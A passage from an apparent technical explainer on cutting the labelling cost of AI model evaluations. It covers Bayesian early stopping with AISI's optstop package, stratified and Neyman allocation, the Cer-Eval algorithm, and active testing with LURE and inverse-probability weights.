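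A stronger prior affects the interval more when the sample is small. An evaluator who expects about 90% accuracy might start from Beta(45, 5), which counts for as much as 50 labels. Nine correct answers out of ten then give an interval of about 81% to 96%. Most of that precision comes from the prior, so the interval will be wrong if the expected accuracy was wrong.

### Partial pooling

Evaluators often run each item several times, and some items are much harder than others. A hierarchical model treats each item's success rate as a draw from a common distribution, which it estimates from all the items together. The estimate for an item with few runs then lies between that item's observed success rate and the average across items. Statisticians call this partial pooling.

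Suppose that items' success rates follow a Beta(8, 2) distribution, which has a mean of 80%. An item that fails its only run gets an estimate of 8/11, or 73%, and one that fails ten out of ten gets 40%. If the rates follow Beta(0.8, 0.2) instead, the mean is the same but most items nearly always succeed or nearly always fail. The two estimates are then 40% and 7%, because a single failure is much stronger evidence about such an item.

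The same approach works for tasks. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) uses it for benchmarks whose tasks differ in size, to make the estimates for tasks with few questions less erratic. However, it introduces some bias for a task on which the model's true accuracy is unusually high or low.

### How optstop decides

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) released optstop, a Python package that stops evaluations on this basis, and its author Toby Pilditch describes it in *Knowing When to Stop*. A trial is one run of the model on one item, and a group is usually one model on one task. If item $i$ succeeds in $s_i$ of $n_i$ runs, the model for right-or-wrong results is

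$$s_i \sim \text{Binomial}(n_i,\theta_i), \qquad \ln\frac{\theta_i}{1-\theta_i} \sim \text{Normal}(\mu,\sigma).$$

Here $\mu$ sets the general level of performance and $\sigma$ the spread between items. Both have default priors, and the package simulates from the posterior to get a 97% interval for the average of the $\theta_i$.

Four rules then control the sampling:

- The package stops repeating an item when that item's interval is narrower than one threshold.
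- It ends the whole group when the group's interval is narrower than a second threshold. A threshold of 0.05 means ±2.5 points.
- As a fallback, it stops when the interval's width has levelled off, which Pilditch calls stabilisation.
- If estimated performance is below 1%, it multiplies the width by five before comparing it with the threshold, and makes the stabilisation rule five times stricter.

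With a 5-point threshold, the first rule hardly ever applies. An item would need 58 identical results in a row, and few evaluations run an item more than ten times. In practice, the savings have to come from the group rule.

### Saved runs and saved items

Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings, each with about 200 items and ten runs per item. The right-or-wrong settings used maths, science and general-knowledge benchmarks. The others used a writing benchmark, with rubric grades from 0 to 10 or with continuous scores. All the trials ran to the end, and the package recorded where it would have stopped. (Two of the trial counts below are worked out from the published averages.)

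| Type of score | Performance | Trials before the stop | Items reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | low (5%) | 318 | 200 |
| Right or wrong | middle (50%) | 815 | 198 of 198 |
| Right or wrong | high (83%) | about 460 | 200 |
| Grades | low | about 490 | 200 |
| Grades | middle | 857 | 200 |
| Grades | high | 152 | 152 |
| Continuous | low | 54 | 54 |
| Continuous | middle | 142 | 142 |
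| Continuous | high | 100 | 100 |

The package would have removed 57% to 97% of the trials, 81% on average. Scores at the stopping point differed from the full-run scores by 0.6 points out of 100 on average and by 2.2 points at most.

In five of the nine settings, including all three with right-or-wrong results, stopping early saved only repeat runs. Every item was still run at least once, so an evaluator who pays for reference answers would have saved nothing on them. In the other four settings, testing stopped with some items never run.

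The saving also depends on the original plan. Running each item once would have removed 90% of the trials without any stopping rule, but it would have missed the precision target for right-or-wrong results. In a leaner test with 100 items and five runs each, the same threshold saved 52% on one right-or-wrong benchmark and 46% on another. AISI's *Optimal stopping* warns that savings are smaller in leaner designs, and suggests that evaluators try the package on finished evaluations before letting it stop live ones.

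Pilditch also tested whether stopping biases the scores. Pooled over the nine settings, the average difference was 0.0003, with a 97% interval from −0.002 to 0.003. This is good evidence against a consistent bias, but errors in opposite directions cancel in an average. For three of the individual settings, the estimates were too uncertain to establish that the difference was negligible.

### Coverage of about 80%

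All these comparisons use the full run as the reference. To check the intervals against a known true value, Pilditch simulated right-or-wrong evaluations with 20, 50 or 100 items and ten runs each, at nine accuracy levels with 25 repetitions. The sample sizes were fixed, so the simulation did not test early stopping. The 94% intervals contained the true value only about 80% of the time, except at accuracies of exactly 0% and 100%, where they never did.

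Pilditch attributes the gap to finite samples and to the indirect way the model estimates a population mean. The more specific cause is probably that the package's intervals are for the average success rate of the items it has tested, while the simulation compared them with the mean of the population those items came from. With the simulation's settings, the choice of items and the randomness of the runs contribute equally to the variance. An interval that accounts only for the randomness of the runs should have coverage of about 82% and an average width of about 7 points at mid-range accuracies. In the simulations, coverage was 80% and the average width was 7.0 points.

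So an optstop interval is best read as an interval for the items tested. In the setting with 50% accuracy, the interval ended at ±2.5 points for the 198 science questions. 815 trials were enough because the model usually gave the same result when it repeated a question, so most of the variation was between questions. For new questions of the same kind, the margin would be roughly ±6 points.

### Does the reason for stopping matter?

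If a model's accuracy is $\theta$, a particular sequence of $k$ right and $n-k$ wrong answers has probability $\theta^k(1-\theta)^{n-k}$. The decision to stop depends only on the labels already collected, so the stopping rule adds no factor that involves $\theta$. The posterior is therefore the same as if the sample size had been fixed in advance. De Heide and Grünwald (2017) recount in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians* that Dennis Lindley and Leonard Savage both argued this way.

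Repeated checks reduce the coverage of a credible interval, just as they do for a confidence interval. With a uniform prior, the 95% interval excludes 50% if the first five answers are all right or all wrong. If a model's accuracy is exactly 50%, the chance of this is 6.25%, already above the nominal 5% error rate.

The Bayesian can reply that few models have an accuracy of exactly 50%. If the evaluator tests many models with accuracies spread evenly from 0% to 100%, only 1.6% of those that answer the first five questions correctly have an accuracy below 50%. This is the probability the posterior gives, and it is correct whatever made the evaluator stop. But if the accuracies are spread evenly between 40% and 60%, the figure is 27%, so the posterior's reliability depends on how well the prior matches the models being tested.

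De Heide and Grünwald tested this dependence in simulations of Bayesian hypothesis tests. When they drew the true values from the prior, the posterior odds were accurate even with early stopping. When they fixed the true effect at one plausible value, the odds were slightly inaccurate with a fixed sample size and much less accurate with early stopping. They conclude that an analyst can ignore the stopping rule only if the prior expresses beliefs the analyst would bet on. Most priors in use are defaults, including optstop's, which is the same for every model and task unless the user changes it.

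Another problem is that the package's item-level prior changes with the item's results. Pilditch acknowledges that the argument about stopping rules doesn't strictly cover such a prior. *Safe Testing* (2019) similarly points out that priors that depend on the sample size don't permit early stopping, even on purely Bayesian terms.

How much coverage falls depends on the stopping rule. In *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing*, Schultzberg and Frånberg (2026) simulated comparisons of two equally good product versions with a flat prior. Stopping once the new version had a 95% probability of being better produced a false winner in 30% of experiments, the same rate as repeatedly checking a frequentist test without adjusting for the repeated checks.

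They also show that a rule based on the Bayes factor, which compares how probable the data are under two hypotheses, kept false winners below 2%. The closed-form betting interval described earlier applies the same principle by keeping every accuracy whose posterior density is more than a twentieth of its prior density. For 240 correct answers out of 300, it is about 7 points wider than the credible interval because its guarantee requires the extra width.

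Because optstop stops when the interval is narrow enough, rather than when it supports a verdict, stopping should usually reduce coverage only slightly. The exception is when performance is near 0% or 100%, because the width then depends heavily on whether a rare success or failure has appeared yet.

### After a run of failures

Take a uniform prior and a model that has failed $n$ times in a row. The narrowest 97% interval runs from 0 to

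$$1-0.03^{1/(n+1)} ,$$

which falls below 5% after 68 failures. If the model really succeeds 2% of the time, it has a 25% chance of failing all 68. The interval of 0% to 5% does contain 2%, but a reader who concludes that the model can't do the task would be badly mistaken, because in 100 attempts it has an 87% chance of at least one success. A single early success would have kept the evaluation going, so the runs that stop soonest are the ones that understate the model.

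With the fivefold caution, the evaluator stops only after 348 failures. A model that succeeds 2% of the time then has less than a 0.1% chance of showing no success. For a model that succeeds 0.5% of the time, that chance falls from 71% to 17%. The extra trials also help if the successes come from only a few items. If the model can solve exactly one of 200 items, an evaluator who stops after 68 different items misses it 66% of the time, while 348 trials are enough to try every item once.

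None of the nine settings was weak enough to trigger this safeguard, so Pilditch tested it on synthetic data. For a model with a nominal success rate of 1% (0.65% in the generated data), the package stopped after 120 trials without the safeguard and estimated 2.7%. With the fivefold factor, it stopped after 910 trials and estimated 0.8%. With factors of 10 and 50, it used 1,590 to 1,920 of the 2,000 trials, and its estimates were little more accurate.

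However, the safeguard switched on below 10% in this test, rather than below the default 1%. The estimate of 2.7% is above that default, so if the package compares the estimate with the threshold, the default setting would have left the safeguard off in the case it is meant for. An evaluator looking for rare successes should probably raise the threshold. The statistical model also keeps every item's success rate above 0.25%, so its interval can never show that a language model succeeds less often than that.

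### When the interval stops changing

The stabilisation rule fits a straight line to the most recent interval widths and stops when the slope is close enough to zero. An interval's width shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, so it flattens out long before further labels become useless, although AISI describes the stopping point as the point where more data would add no information.

For independent labels at 50% accuracy, the 97% interval has a width of about $2.17/\sqrt n$, and each new label reduces it by about $1.085/n^{1.5}$. An evaluator who recomputes the interval after every ten labels, and stops when the width changes by less than 0.001 (the tolerance in Pilditch's test of this rule), would stop at about 490 labels, with a half-width of 4.9 points. An evaluator who recomputes after every label would stop at about 106 labels, with a half-width of 10.6 points. The stopping point therefore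 depends on how often the evaluator checks, and a small change in width is not evidence of precision. In Pilditch's test, the rule saved 75% to 81% of the trials whether the target width was 5 points or half a point.

The default tolerance is 100 times stricter, and none of the nine settings would have met it. In the example with updates every ten labels, meeting it would take more than 10,000 labels, and the interval would have passed the 5-point threshold long before then. The rule therefore has little effect, good or bad, at the default settings.

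Qu, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient MAP Estimation of LLM Judgment Performance with Prior Transfer*, use a similar rule to estimate how often a panel of up to 11 automatic judges reaches the right majority verdict. The judges' votes cluster near all right and all wrong, so they model the number of correct votes as a mixture of two Beta-Binomial distributions, one for easy questions and one for hard ones. In a Beta-Binomial distribution, the success rate varies from question to question. The mixture correctly predicts that the panel's error rate levels off as the panel grows, whereas a binomial model, which assumes that judges err independently, predicts that the error rate keeps falling.

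Their stopping rule is weaker. It ends labelling when one more label barely changes a quantile that measures how far the vote counts typically lie from their average. In their proof, they conclude from this that the estimate is close to its final value, which doesn't follow. Depending on the judge model, labelling stopped after an average of 43 to 53 questions, and the estimated error rates were off by 6.4 to 8.6 percentage points on average. The binomial model's estimates were off by 9.8 to 15.0 points. But counting how often the majority was right on that many randomly chosen questions would give an average error of at most about 6 points, without modelling the votes.

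## Dividing the pool into groups of similar difficulty

A random sample can by chance contain too many easy questions, which makes the score too high. An evaluator who knows roughly which questions are easy for the model can prevent this by sorting the pool into groups of similar difficulty and deciding in advance how many questions to label in each. Survey statisticians call the groups strata and the method stratified sampling.

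### Group weights and allocation

Suppose group $h$ contains $N_h$ of the pool's $N$ items, so that its weight is $W_h = N_h/N$. The evaluator draws $n_h$ items at random from each group and combines the group averages $\bar z_h$ according to these weights:

$$\hat\theta = \sum_h W_h\,\bar z_h .$$

The weights come from the pool, so a group can get more or less than its share of the labels without biasing the estimate. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, prove that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed grouping, as long as every group gets at least one label. Its variance, in the form given by Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026), in *TS-Neyman*, is

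$$\sum_h W_h^2\left(1-\frac{n_h}{N_h}\right)\frac{S_h^2}{n_h} ,$$

where $S_h^2$ is the variance of the results within group $h$. For right-or-wrong labels, this is almost exactly $\theta_h(1-\theta_h)$, where $\theta_h$ is the group's accuracy.

Under proportional allocation, each group gets labels in proportion to its size. To see what this saves, split the variance of a single label into a part within groups and a part between them:

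$$\theta(1-\theta) = \sum_h W_h\,\theta_h(1-\theta_h) + \sum_h W_h(\theta_h-\theta)^2 .$$

Proportional allocation removes the last term because every sample contains the same mix of groups as the pool. It is therefore never worse than uniform sampling when the pool is large.

Jerzy Neyman showed in 1934 how to minimize the variance if the spreads $S_h$ are known. Each $n_h$ should be proportional to $W_hS_h$, so larger and more variable groups get more labels. In a large pool, the minimum variance is $\left(\sum_h W_hS_h\right)^2/n$.

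Take a pool with two equal halves, on which the model is 95% and 55% accurate. The overall accuracy is 75%. These are the results for 300 labels:

| Sampling | Labels in easy half | Labels in hard half | Variance compared with uniform | 95% half-width (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | about 150 | about 150 | 100% | 4.9 |
| Proportional | 150 | 150 | 79% | 4.3 |
| Neyman | 91 | 209 | 68% | 4.0 |
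| Neyman with the halves confused | 209 | 91 | 118% | 5.3 |

Proportional allocation cuts the variance by 21%, so 300 labels give the same precision as 381 drawn uniformly. Neyman allocation cuts it by 32%, which makes them equivalent to 440. But an evaluator who misjudges which half is more variable gets a less precise estimate than without groups.

Grouping is worthwhile only if accuracy differs a lot between groups. If the halves had accuracies of 80% and 70%, even Neyman allocation would save less than 2% of the labels. The savings are smaller for population accuracy, because grouping doesn't reduce the error from the choice of the pool.

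### Where the groups come from

Subjects are the simplest basis for grouping, since most benchmarks already list them. Grouping by subject helps only if the model's accuracy varies widely between subjects.

If the model has already answered the questions, its confidence may be a better guide to their difficulty. Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, compared ways of forming ten groups for image classifiers. Grouping by confidence usually worked better than grouping by embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent an image's content. Images with similar content can differ in difficulty. Grouping by a stronger model's estimate of how likely each answer was to be right worked better still.

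The reduction in labels ranged from none to tenfold, depending on the dataset. On the dataset with no reduction, right and wrong answers had similar confidence scores. When groups are uninformative like this, proportional allocation performs about as well as uniform sampling.

Liu, Liu and colleagues tested language models on questions grouped by a smaller model's answers. The smaller model answers each question ten times, and the more its answers differ in meaning, the harder the question presumably is. Questions on which all ten answers agree form one group, and the rest form four groups of equal size. To approximate Neyman allocation, the method estimates each group's spread from how strongly the ten answers agree. It adds a constant to this estimate, so no group gets more than about 1.7 times as many labels per item as another.

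On MMLU-Redux, a cleaned set of 3,000 academic questions, the squared error was 91% of uniform sampling's with proportional allocation, 84% with the approximate Neyman allocation, and 83% with allocation based on the true spreads. Across four benchmarks, the method needed 15% to 28% fewer labels than uniform sampling for the same precision. Five groups gave slightly lower errors than two, three or eight, but the difference between five and eight is small enough to be noise.

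Two models' answers can also define the groups. *AB/BA analysis* (2022), a paper on detecting spoken keywords, separates recordings on which two models agree from those on which they disagree. In its example, the models disagree on 10% of recordings, and the false-positive rate is 20% there and 5% elsewhere. The paper calculates a saving of 24% with Neyman allocation, assuming an overall rate of 8%. But the group rates imply an overall rate of 6.5%, which reduces the saving to about 8%.

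### When the evaluator has to guess the spreads

Neyman allocation needs the spread within each group, which the evaluator doesn't know before labelling. Fogliato and colleagues estimated it from confidence scores, and the result was sometimes worse than uniform sampling. On one dataset, the group with confidence near 100% got too few labels because its answers were wrong more often than the scores implied. The problem disappeared when they used a stronger model's scores and first adjusted them to match actual accuracy. But the adjustment used labels from a separate half of the data, which an evaluator would have to pay for.

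In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness when they grouped answers by an automatic judge's score. They recommend starting with proportional allocation and using unequal allocation only with further evidence that it helps.

The evaluator can also estimate the spreads from a pilot sample, but a very small pilot can bias the accuracy estimate. Suppose a model is 90% accurate on one group and the pilot includes five items from it. There is a 59% chance that all five answers are right, which makes the estimated spread zero. If the evaluator allocates labels using this estimate, the group gets no more labels and its estimated accuracy stays at 100%. If the pilot contains a wrong answer and the evaluator therefore labels 95 more items, the accuracy estimate from all 100 items averages 89.3%. The average over both cases is 95.6%, which is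 5.6 points too high.

Morikawa and colleagues found that, after small pilots, simple rules of this kind could have more than ten times the squared error of the best allocation. Before each label, their method draws a variance for each group from a Bayesian posterior, then labels an item from the group where the drawn variance implies the largest gain in precision. A group with few labels has a very uncertain variance, so the method keeps returning to it. In a test on online comments, with five equal groups based on confidence, the method's squared error was within about 8% of the best possible and 7% to 14% lower than with equal allocation. The proof that the method approaches Neyman allocation holds only in the limit of many labels.

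Even a more cautious use of a pilot can make intervals too narrow. Liu, Zou and colleagues evaluated 19 question-answering systems, allocating labels using both pilot results and automatic scores. This lowered the error for 17 systems compared with using the scores alone. But when the pilot labels also counted towards the final estimate, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time.

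### The Cer-Eval algorithm

*Cer-Eval*, the 2025 paper whose bound on the number of labels came up earlier, also contains an algorithm that learns the groups during labelling. Wang and colleagues call their result for each item a loss, which is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, or something in between for partial credit. The algorithm works as follows:

1. **Warm start.** Label a first batch of items.
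2. **Grouping.** Sort the labelled items into bands by their loss. Then put every item in the pool into the band of its nearest labelled neighbour, where distance is measured between text embeddings. Try several numbers of bands and keep the grouping that gives the narrowest interval. For right-or-wrong labels there are at most two groups, the items nearest to a right answer and those nearest to a wrong one.
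3. **Radius per group.** For each of the $K$ groups, compute a half-width that is valid under continuous checking. With $n_k$ labels and an observed variance of $v_k$, it is

$$\varepsilon_k = \tfrac23\eta_k^2 + 2\eta_k\sqrt{v_k+\eta_k+\eta_k^2}, \qquad \eta_k = \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(\log_2 n_k+1)+\ln(16K/\delta)}{n_k}} .$$

4. **Stopping.** Average the group estimates and the half-widths, weighting each group by its size. Stop if the combined half-width has reached the target or no items are left.
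5. **Next group.** Otherwise, label a random item from the group where one more label would narrow the combined interval most, and return to step 2.

Averaging the half-widths gives a valid bound, but a wider one than necessary, because it allows for every group's estimate being too high or too low at once, whereas independent errors partly cancel. In the example with accuracies of 95% and 55%, 10,000 labels give a half-width of 3.2 points without groups and 4.3 points with two. Splitting the pool therefore helps the algorithm only when nearly all answers look right in one group and nearly all look wrong in the other.

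### Results on three benchmarks

Wang and colleagues compared the algorithm with labelling every item, using GPT-4o and three smaller models. The benchmarks were MMLU (14,042 multiple-choice questions), the mathematics set MATH, and AlpacaEval, which measures how often a model's answers beat those of a reference model. With all of MMLU labelled, a one-sided Hoeffding bound has a half-width of 1.03 points. For GPT-4o on MMLU and MATH, the algorithm reached the same half-width as full labelling with 5% to 10% fewer labels, and a half-width 1.5 times as large with 30% to 40% fewer. On AlpacaEval, the saving at the larger half-width was 10%.

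Most of this reduction comes from accepting a wider interval. With the same Hoeffding bound, a fixed random sample needs 56% fewer items if the half-width is 1.5 times as large. But unlike a fixed sample, the algorithm is meant to allow checks after every label.

The formula in step 3 also can't produce the reported savings. For a model with 85% accuracy on MMLU, it gives a half-width of about 1.7 points even with two perfectly pure groups and all 14,042 labels. The experiments presumably used a tighter formula than the published one.

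Wang and colleagues also ran the algorithm on more than 200 models on AlpacaEval. Larger models tended to need more labels for the same precision, and a plot of the number of labels against the score showed that this was because their scores were closer to 50%, the worst case for precision, rather than because of their size. The number of labels needed should therefore fall again as scores rise above 50%.

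### Groups learned from the same labels

The guarantee for this algorithm assumes a fixed grouping, but step 2 forms new groups using the labels as they come in. *CELEUS* points out this gap and tests its consequences on synthetic data. Each item in the test belongs to a hidden class with an error rate between 10% and 90%, and its embedding is unrelated to the class or the result. *Cer-Eval* stopped when its interval was 5 points wide. The interval missed the true value in 16.1% of 50,000 trials, against a nominal 5%. Intervals from the methods in *CELEUS* missed it in 2% to 3%.

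The interval can be too narrow because the same labels both define the groups and measure how much results vary within them. A labelled item used to define the groups is its own nearest neighbour, so items the model answered correctly go into one group and items it answered incorrectly go into the other. The observed variance in each group is then close to zero. If the embeddings contain no information about difficulty, the unlabelled items in the two groups are equally hard, yet the interval is as narrow as if the groups separated easy items from hard ones perfectly. Wang and colleagues use only a random subset of the labelled items to define the groups, which reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

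The paper's own experiments had no misses in 20 repetitions per setting, which is unlikely to be luck. A method that misses 16.1% of the time would have a 3% chance of no misses in one setting, and the experiments covered 12 combinations of model and benchmark.

The width of the intervals is a better explanation. Suppose the algorithm labels 65% of MMLU and stops at 1.55 points for a model with 85% accuracy. The average of a random sample of that size is typically within about 0.2 points of the accuracy on the full set, which was the value the intervals had to contain. An interval seven times as wide as the typical error will almost never miss, even if the grouping is bad, so the original experiments could not have revealed the problem. The synthetic test was designed to expose it, and the miss rate is probably lower on real benchmarks, where embeddings are usually related to difficulty.

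The simplest solution is to define the groups before labelling starts, using subjects, confidence scores or a smaller model's answers. The guarantee for fixed groups still holds if the evaluator decides during labelling which group to sample next.

If the groups have to come from labels, the evaluator can use separate labels for grouping. They label a random first batch of $m$ items, use it to divide the remaining items into groups, and then keep those groups fixed. The labels from the first batch are not wasted when the target is pool accuracy, because the results on those items are known exactly. With $\bar z_0$ as the average result in the first batch and $\hat\theta_{\text{rest}}$ as the stratified estimate from new labels, the estimate for the whole pool is

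$$\hat\theta = \frac mN\,\bar z_0 + \left(1-\frac mN\right)\hat\theta_{\text{rest}} .$$

Only the estimate for the remaining items needs an interval, and its half-width is multiplied by $1-m/N$. Dividing the labels this way also prevents the bias from small pilots if the evaluator uses the first batch to choose the allocation and estimates accuracy on the remaining items using only new labels.

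## Choosing items with unequal probabilities

Stratified sampling gives every item in a group the same chance of selection. An evaluator who has a separate prediction for each item can instead give each item its own chance, so that more labels go to items whose results are hard to predict. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) developed this approach for machine learning models in *Active Testing*. The plain average of such a sample is biased, but the evaluator knows the selection chances and can correct for them.

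### Removing the bias with weights

The earlier pool has two equal halves, and a model is 95% accurate on the easy half and 55% on the hard half, or 75% overall. If the evaluator picks items from the hard half three times as often as from the easy half, three quarters of the labels come from the hard half, and the plain average tends towards $0.25\times 95 + 0.75\times 55 = 65\%$.

Inverse-probability weighting divides each result by its item's chance of selection. Let $q_i$ be the chance that a draw picks item $i$, and suppose for now that the same item can come up twice. The estimate from $n$ draws is

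$$\hat\theta = \frac1n\sum_{i\in S}\frac{z_i}{Nq_i} .$$

To see that it is unbiased, take the mean of a single term over all the items that the draw could have picked:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{z_i}{Nq_i}\right] = \sum_{j=1}^N q_j\,\frac{z_j}{Nq_j} = \frac1N\sum_{j=1}^N z_j = \theta .$$

The selection chances cancel in the weighted average, so the estimate is right on average whatever chances the evaluator sets, as long as none is zero. In the example, results from the hard half get a weight of 2/3 and results from the easy half get a weight of 2. The weighted average is then $0.25\times 2\times 95 + 0.75\times\frac23\times 55 = 75\%$.

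### The LURE weights for draws without replacement

If the evaluator never labels an item twice, the simple formula no longer works, because later draws can't pick the items that already have labels. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, solve this by adding the known results back in. Let $i_m$ be the $m$-th item picked and $q_m$ its chance of selection among the items still unlabelled. Then

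$$a_m = \frac1N\left(\sum_{t<m} z_{i_t} + \frac{z_{i_m}}{q_m}\right)$$

is an unbiased estimate of pool accuracy. The first part is the total for the labelled items, and by the argument above, the second part has the total for the remaining items as its mean. This also holds if the evaluator uses earlier labels to set the next chances.

Averaging the $a_m$ gives an unbiased estimate that Farquhar and colleagues call PURE, but it counts early labels more than late ones. Their preferred estimate, LURE (levelled unbiased risk estimator), gives the later $a_m$ more influence to even this out. It comes to $\frac1n\sum_m v_m z_{i_m}$, with the weights

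$$v_m = 1+\frac{N-n}{N-m}\left(\frac{1}{(N-m+1)\,q_m}-1\right).$$

Under uniform sampling, each of the $N-m+1$ remaining items is picked with probability $q_m = 1/(N-m+1)$. The bracket is then zero, every weight is 1, and LURE is the plain average. The weights also approach 1 as the evaluator labels more of the pool, and when the whole pool is labelled, the estimate equals the pool accuracy exactly. With 300 labels from a pool of 10,000, an item picked first at twice the uniform probability gets a weight of 0.51, and one picked first at half the uniform probability gets 1.97.

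### How weighting can increase the error

An unbiased estimate can still be a bad one. In a large pool, where replacement makes little difference, the variance of a single weighted result is

$$\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^N\frac{z_j}{Nq_j}-\theta^2 .$$

Suppose that a model is 95% accurate, that the selection probabilities are unrelated to which answers are right, and that the inverse weight $1/(Nq_j)$ averages 1.2 over the pool, as it would if the evaluator picked one half of the items about 2.4 times as often as the other. The variance per label is then $0.95\times1.2-0.95^2 = 0.2375$. For a plain random sample it is $0.95\times0.05 = 0.0475$, one fifth as much, so 300 labels chosen with these unequal probabilities give the same precision as 60 chosen by plain random sampling.

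The extra variance comes from the weights. Nearly every answer is right, so the estimate is roughly 95% of the average weight in the sample, which varies from sample to sample. Even a perfect model could get an estimate of 103% or 97%.

Estimating the weighted share of wrong answers and subtracting it from 100% avoids most of this extra variance. Right answers then count as zero, whatever their weight, so the variance falls to $0.05\times1.2-0.05^2 = 0.0575$, only 21% above that of a random sample.

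### Subtracting a prediction first

Counting wrong answers amounts to predicting that every answer is right and weighting only the departures from that prediction. The evaluator can do the same with a prediction $p_j$ for each item, a number between 0 and 1 from a smaller model, for example:

$$\hat\theta = \frac1N\sum_{j=1}^N p_j+\frac1n\sum_{i\in S}\frac{z_i-p_i}{Nq_i} .$$

The first term is the average prediction over the whole pool. The expected value of the second term is the average prediction error, so the sum is unbiased even if the predictions are bad. *CELEUS* uses the same construction for draws without replacement.

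In the example with 95% accuracy, suppose the evaluator predicts 0.95 for every item. The squared differences $(z_j-0.95)^2$ average 0.0475, and the uneven weights raise the variance to $1.2\times0.0475$, which is 1.2 times the variance of a random sample instead of five times. Even predicting 0.5 for every item would reduce the variance to about twice that of a random sample.

The same formula shows which items to pick. If item $j$ has a chance $p_j$ of being right, given everything the evaluator knows about it, the expected squared difference is $p_j(1-p_j)$. The selection chances should therefore minimise $\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)/q_j$. Because the chances sum to 1, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

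$$\sum_{j=1}^N\frac{p_j(1-p_j)}{q_j} \ge \left(\sum_{j=1}^N\sqrt{p_j(1-p_j)}\right)^2 ,$$

with equality when $q_j$ is proportional to $\sqrt{p_j(1-p_j)}$. An item with a 50% chance of being right should come up about five times as often as one with a 99% chance. Items that the model almost certainly gets wrong also need few labels, because the prediction already accounts for them.

In *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025) prove a more general version for evaluators who decide separately for each item whether to buy a label. The best probability of labelling an item is proportional to the square root of its expected squared prediction error, up to a maximum of 1. If that expected error is the same for every item, this is uniform sampling. If labels differ in price, a similar calculation divides $p_j(1-p_j)$ by the item's price before taking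 the square root.

For the pool with accuracies of 95% and 55%, suppose the evaluator knows these two figures and uses them as predictions. These are the variances compared with a plain random sample:

| What the evaluator weights | Selection chance | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | proportional to $1-p$ | 1,048% |
| Wrong answers | proportional to $1-p$ | 100% |
| Wrong answers | proportional to $\sqrt{1-p}$ | 73% |
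| Result minus prediction | equal for all items | 79% |
| Result minus prediction | proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ | 68% |

The last two rows match proportional and Neyman allocation in the previous section. Selection by $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ is in effect Neyman allocation with each item as its own group. Most of the gain comes from the predictions, and unequal selection adds less.

In the second row, items are picked in proportion to their expected loss, as Kossen and colleagues recommend. For accuracy, the expected loss is the predicted chance of a wrong answer, $1-p$. If these predictions are correct and none is exactly zero, the variance in a large pool is the same as for uniform sampling. The rule finds more wrong answers, but it gives very large weights to the few that turn up among items it rarely picks. In *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026)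 instead use the square root of the expected squared loss, which for weighted wrong answers is $\sqrt{1-p}$.

### A floor on the selection chances

Weighting cannot correct for items that have no chance of being selected. Suppose a predictor is certain that the model answers 20% of the pool correctly, so the evaluator never labels those items, but the model gets 3% of them wrong. The estimate will be 0.6 points too high, however many other items the evaluator labels.

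Very small selection probabilities are also a problem. In the pool above, an item with a predicted accuracy of 99.99% would be about 1/36 as likely to be selected as under uniform sampling. If the evaluator selects it and the answer is wrong, that one label out of 300 lowers the estimate by 12 percentage points.

The usual remedy is to mix the chosen probabilities with uniform ones. At step $m$, item $i$ gets the chance

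$$(1-\varepsilon)\,q_m(i)+\frac{\varepsilon}{N-m+1} .$$

With $\varepsilon=0.1$, every remaining item keeps at least a tenth of the chance it would have under uniform sampling, and the same unexpected result lowers the estimate by under 3 points. If the predictions are right on average, mixing in uniform sampling raises the variance by at most 11%, because it reduces no item's chance by more than a tenth.

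But this floor only guarantees that the variance is at most ten times that of uniform sampling with the same predictions. For a stronger guarantee, the evaluator has to adjust the mixture to the quality of the predictions. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) do this in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*. Their method moves closer to uniform sampling when the uncertainty scores are unreliable, and they show that the resulting estimator is never worse than the one from uniform sampling.

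### Tests on image classifiers and language models

Kossen and colleagues evaluated active testing mainly on image classifiers. A second model, the surrogate, predicts the correct label for each image, and the evaluator picks images with probability proportional to the tested model's expected loss under those predictions. For the same precision, this method needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, and about half as many on the harder CIFAR-100.

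These results are mostly for cross-entropy loss, which is higher the less probability a model gives to the correct class. Some images have losses orders of magnitude larger than others, so finding those images matters much more than finding errors does when estimating accuracy, where every wrong answer counts the same. Kossen and colleagues report similar savings for accuracy on CIFAR-10, even though the same rule has no advantage in the large-pool calculation above. They compare median squared errors over repeated runs, and a median is barely affected by the occasional run with a very large error. They also set a minimum selection probability, which limits the largest weights. Both choices may explain part of the difference.

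Using the tested model's own uncertainty as the surrogate was worse than random sampling for a network trained on only 250 Fashion-MNIST images, because a model's uncertainty is low on its confident mistakes. A random forest, a much simpler kind of model, was the best surrogate in that test. It made different mistakes from the network, which helped to find the network's mistakes.

Retraining a surrogate after every label would take a lot of computation for language models. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) instead use a fixed surrogate, a language model with a few labelled examples in its prompt. They tested versions of Llama 2 and Gemma 3 on text classification tasks. On four of these tasks, with up to 400 labels, active testing typically had a 32% lower squared error than random sampling, so 100 actively chosen labels gave about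 the same error as 147 random ones. A surrogate with 7 billion parameters was good enough to choose items for a model ten times its size.

One version picks items by the surrogate's uncertainty alone. The evaluator then needs to run the large model only on the selected items, which avoids the main extra computation in this kind of method. The savings are again measured by the median squared error in estimating a logarithmic loss, and don't carry over directly to accuracy. On MMLU, which is harder, active testing still did better than random sampling in most cases, but not for the strongest model setup.

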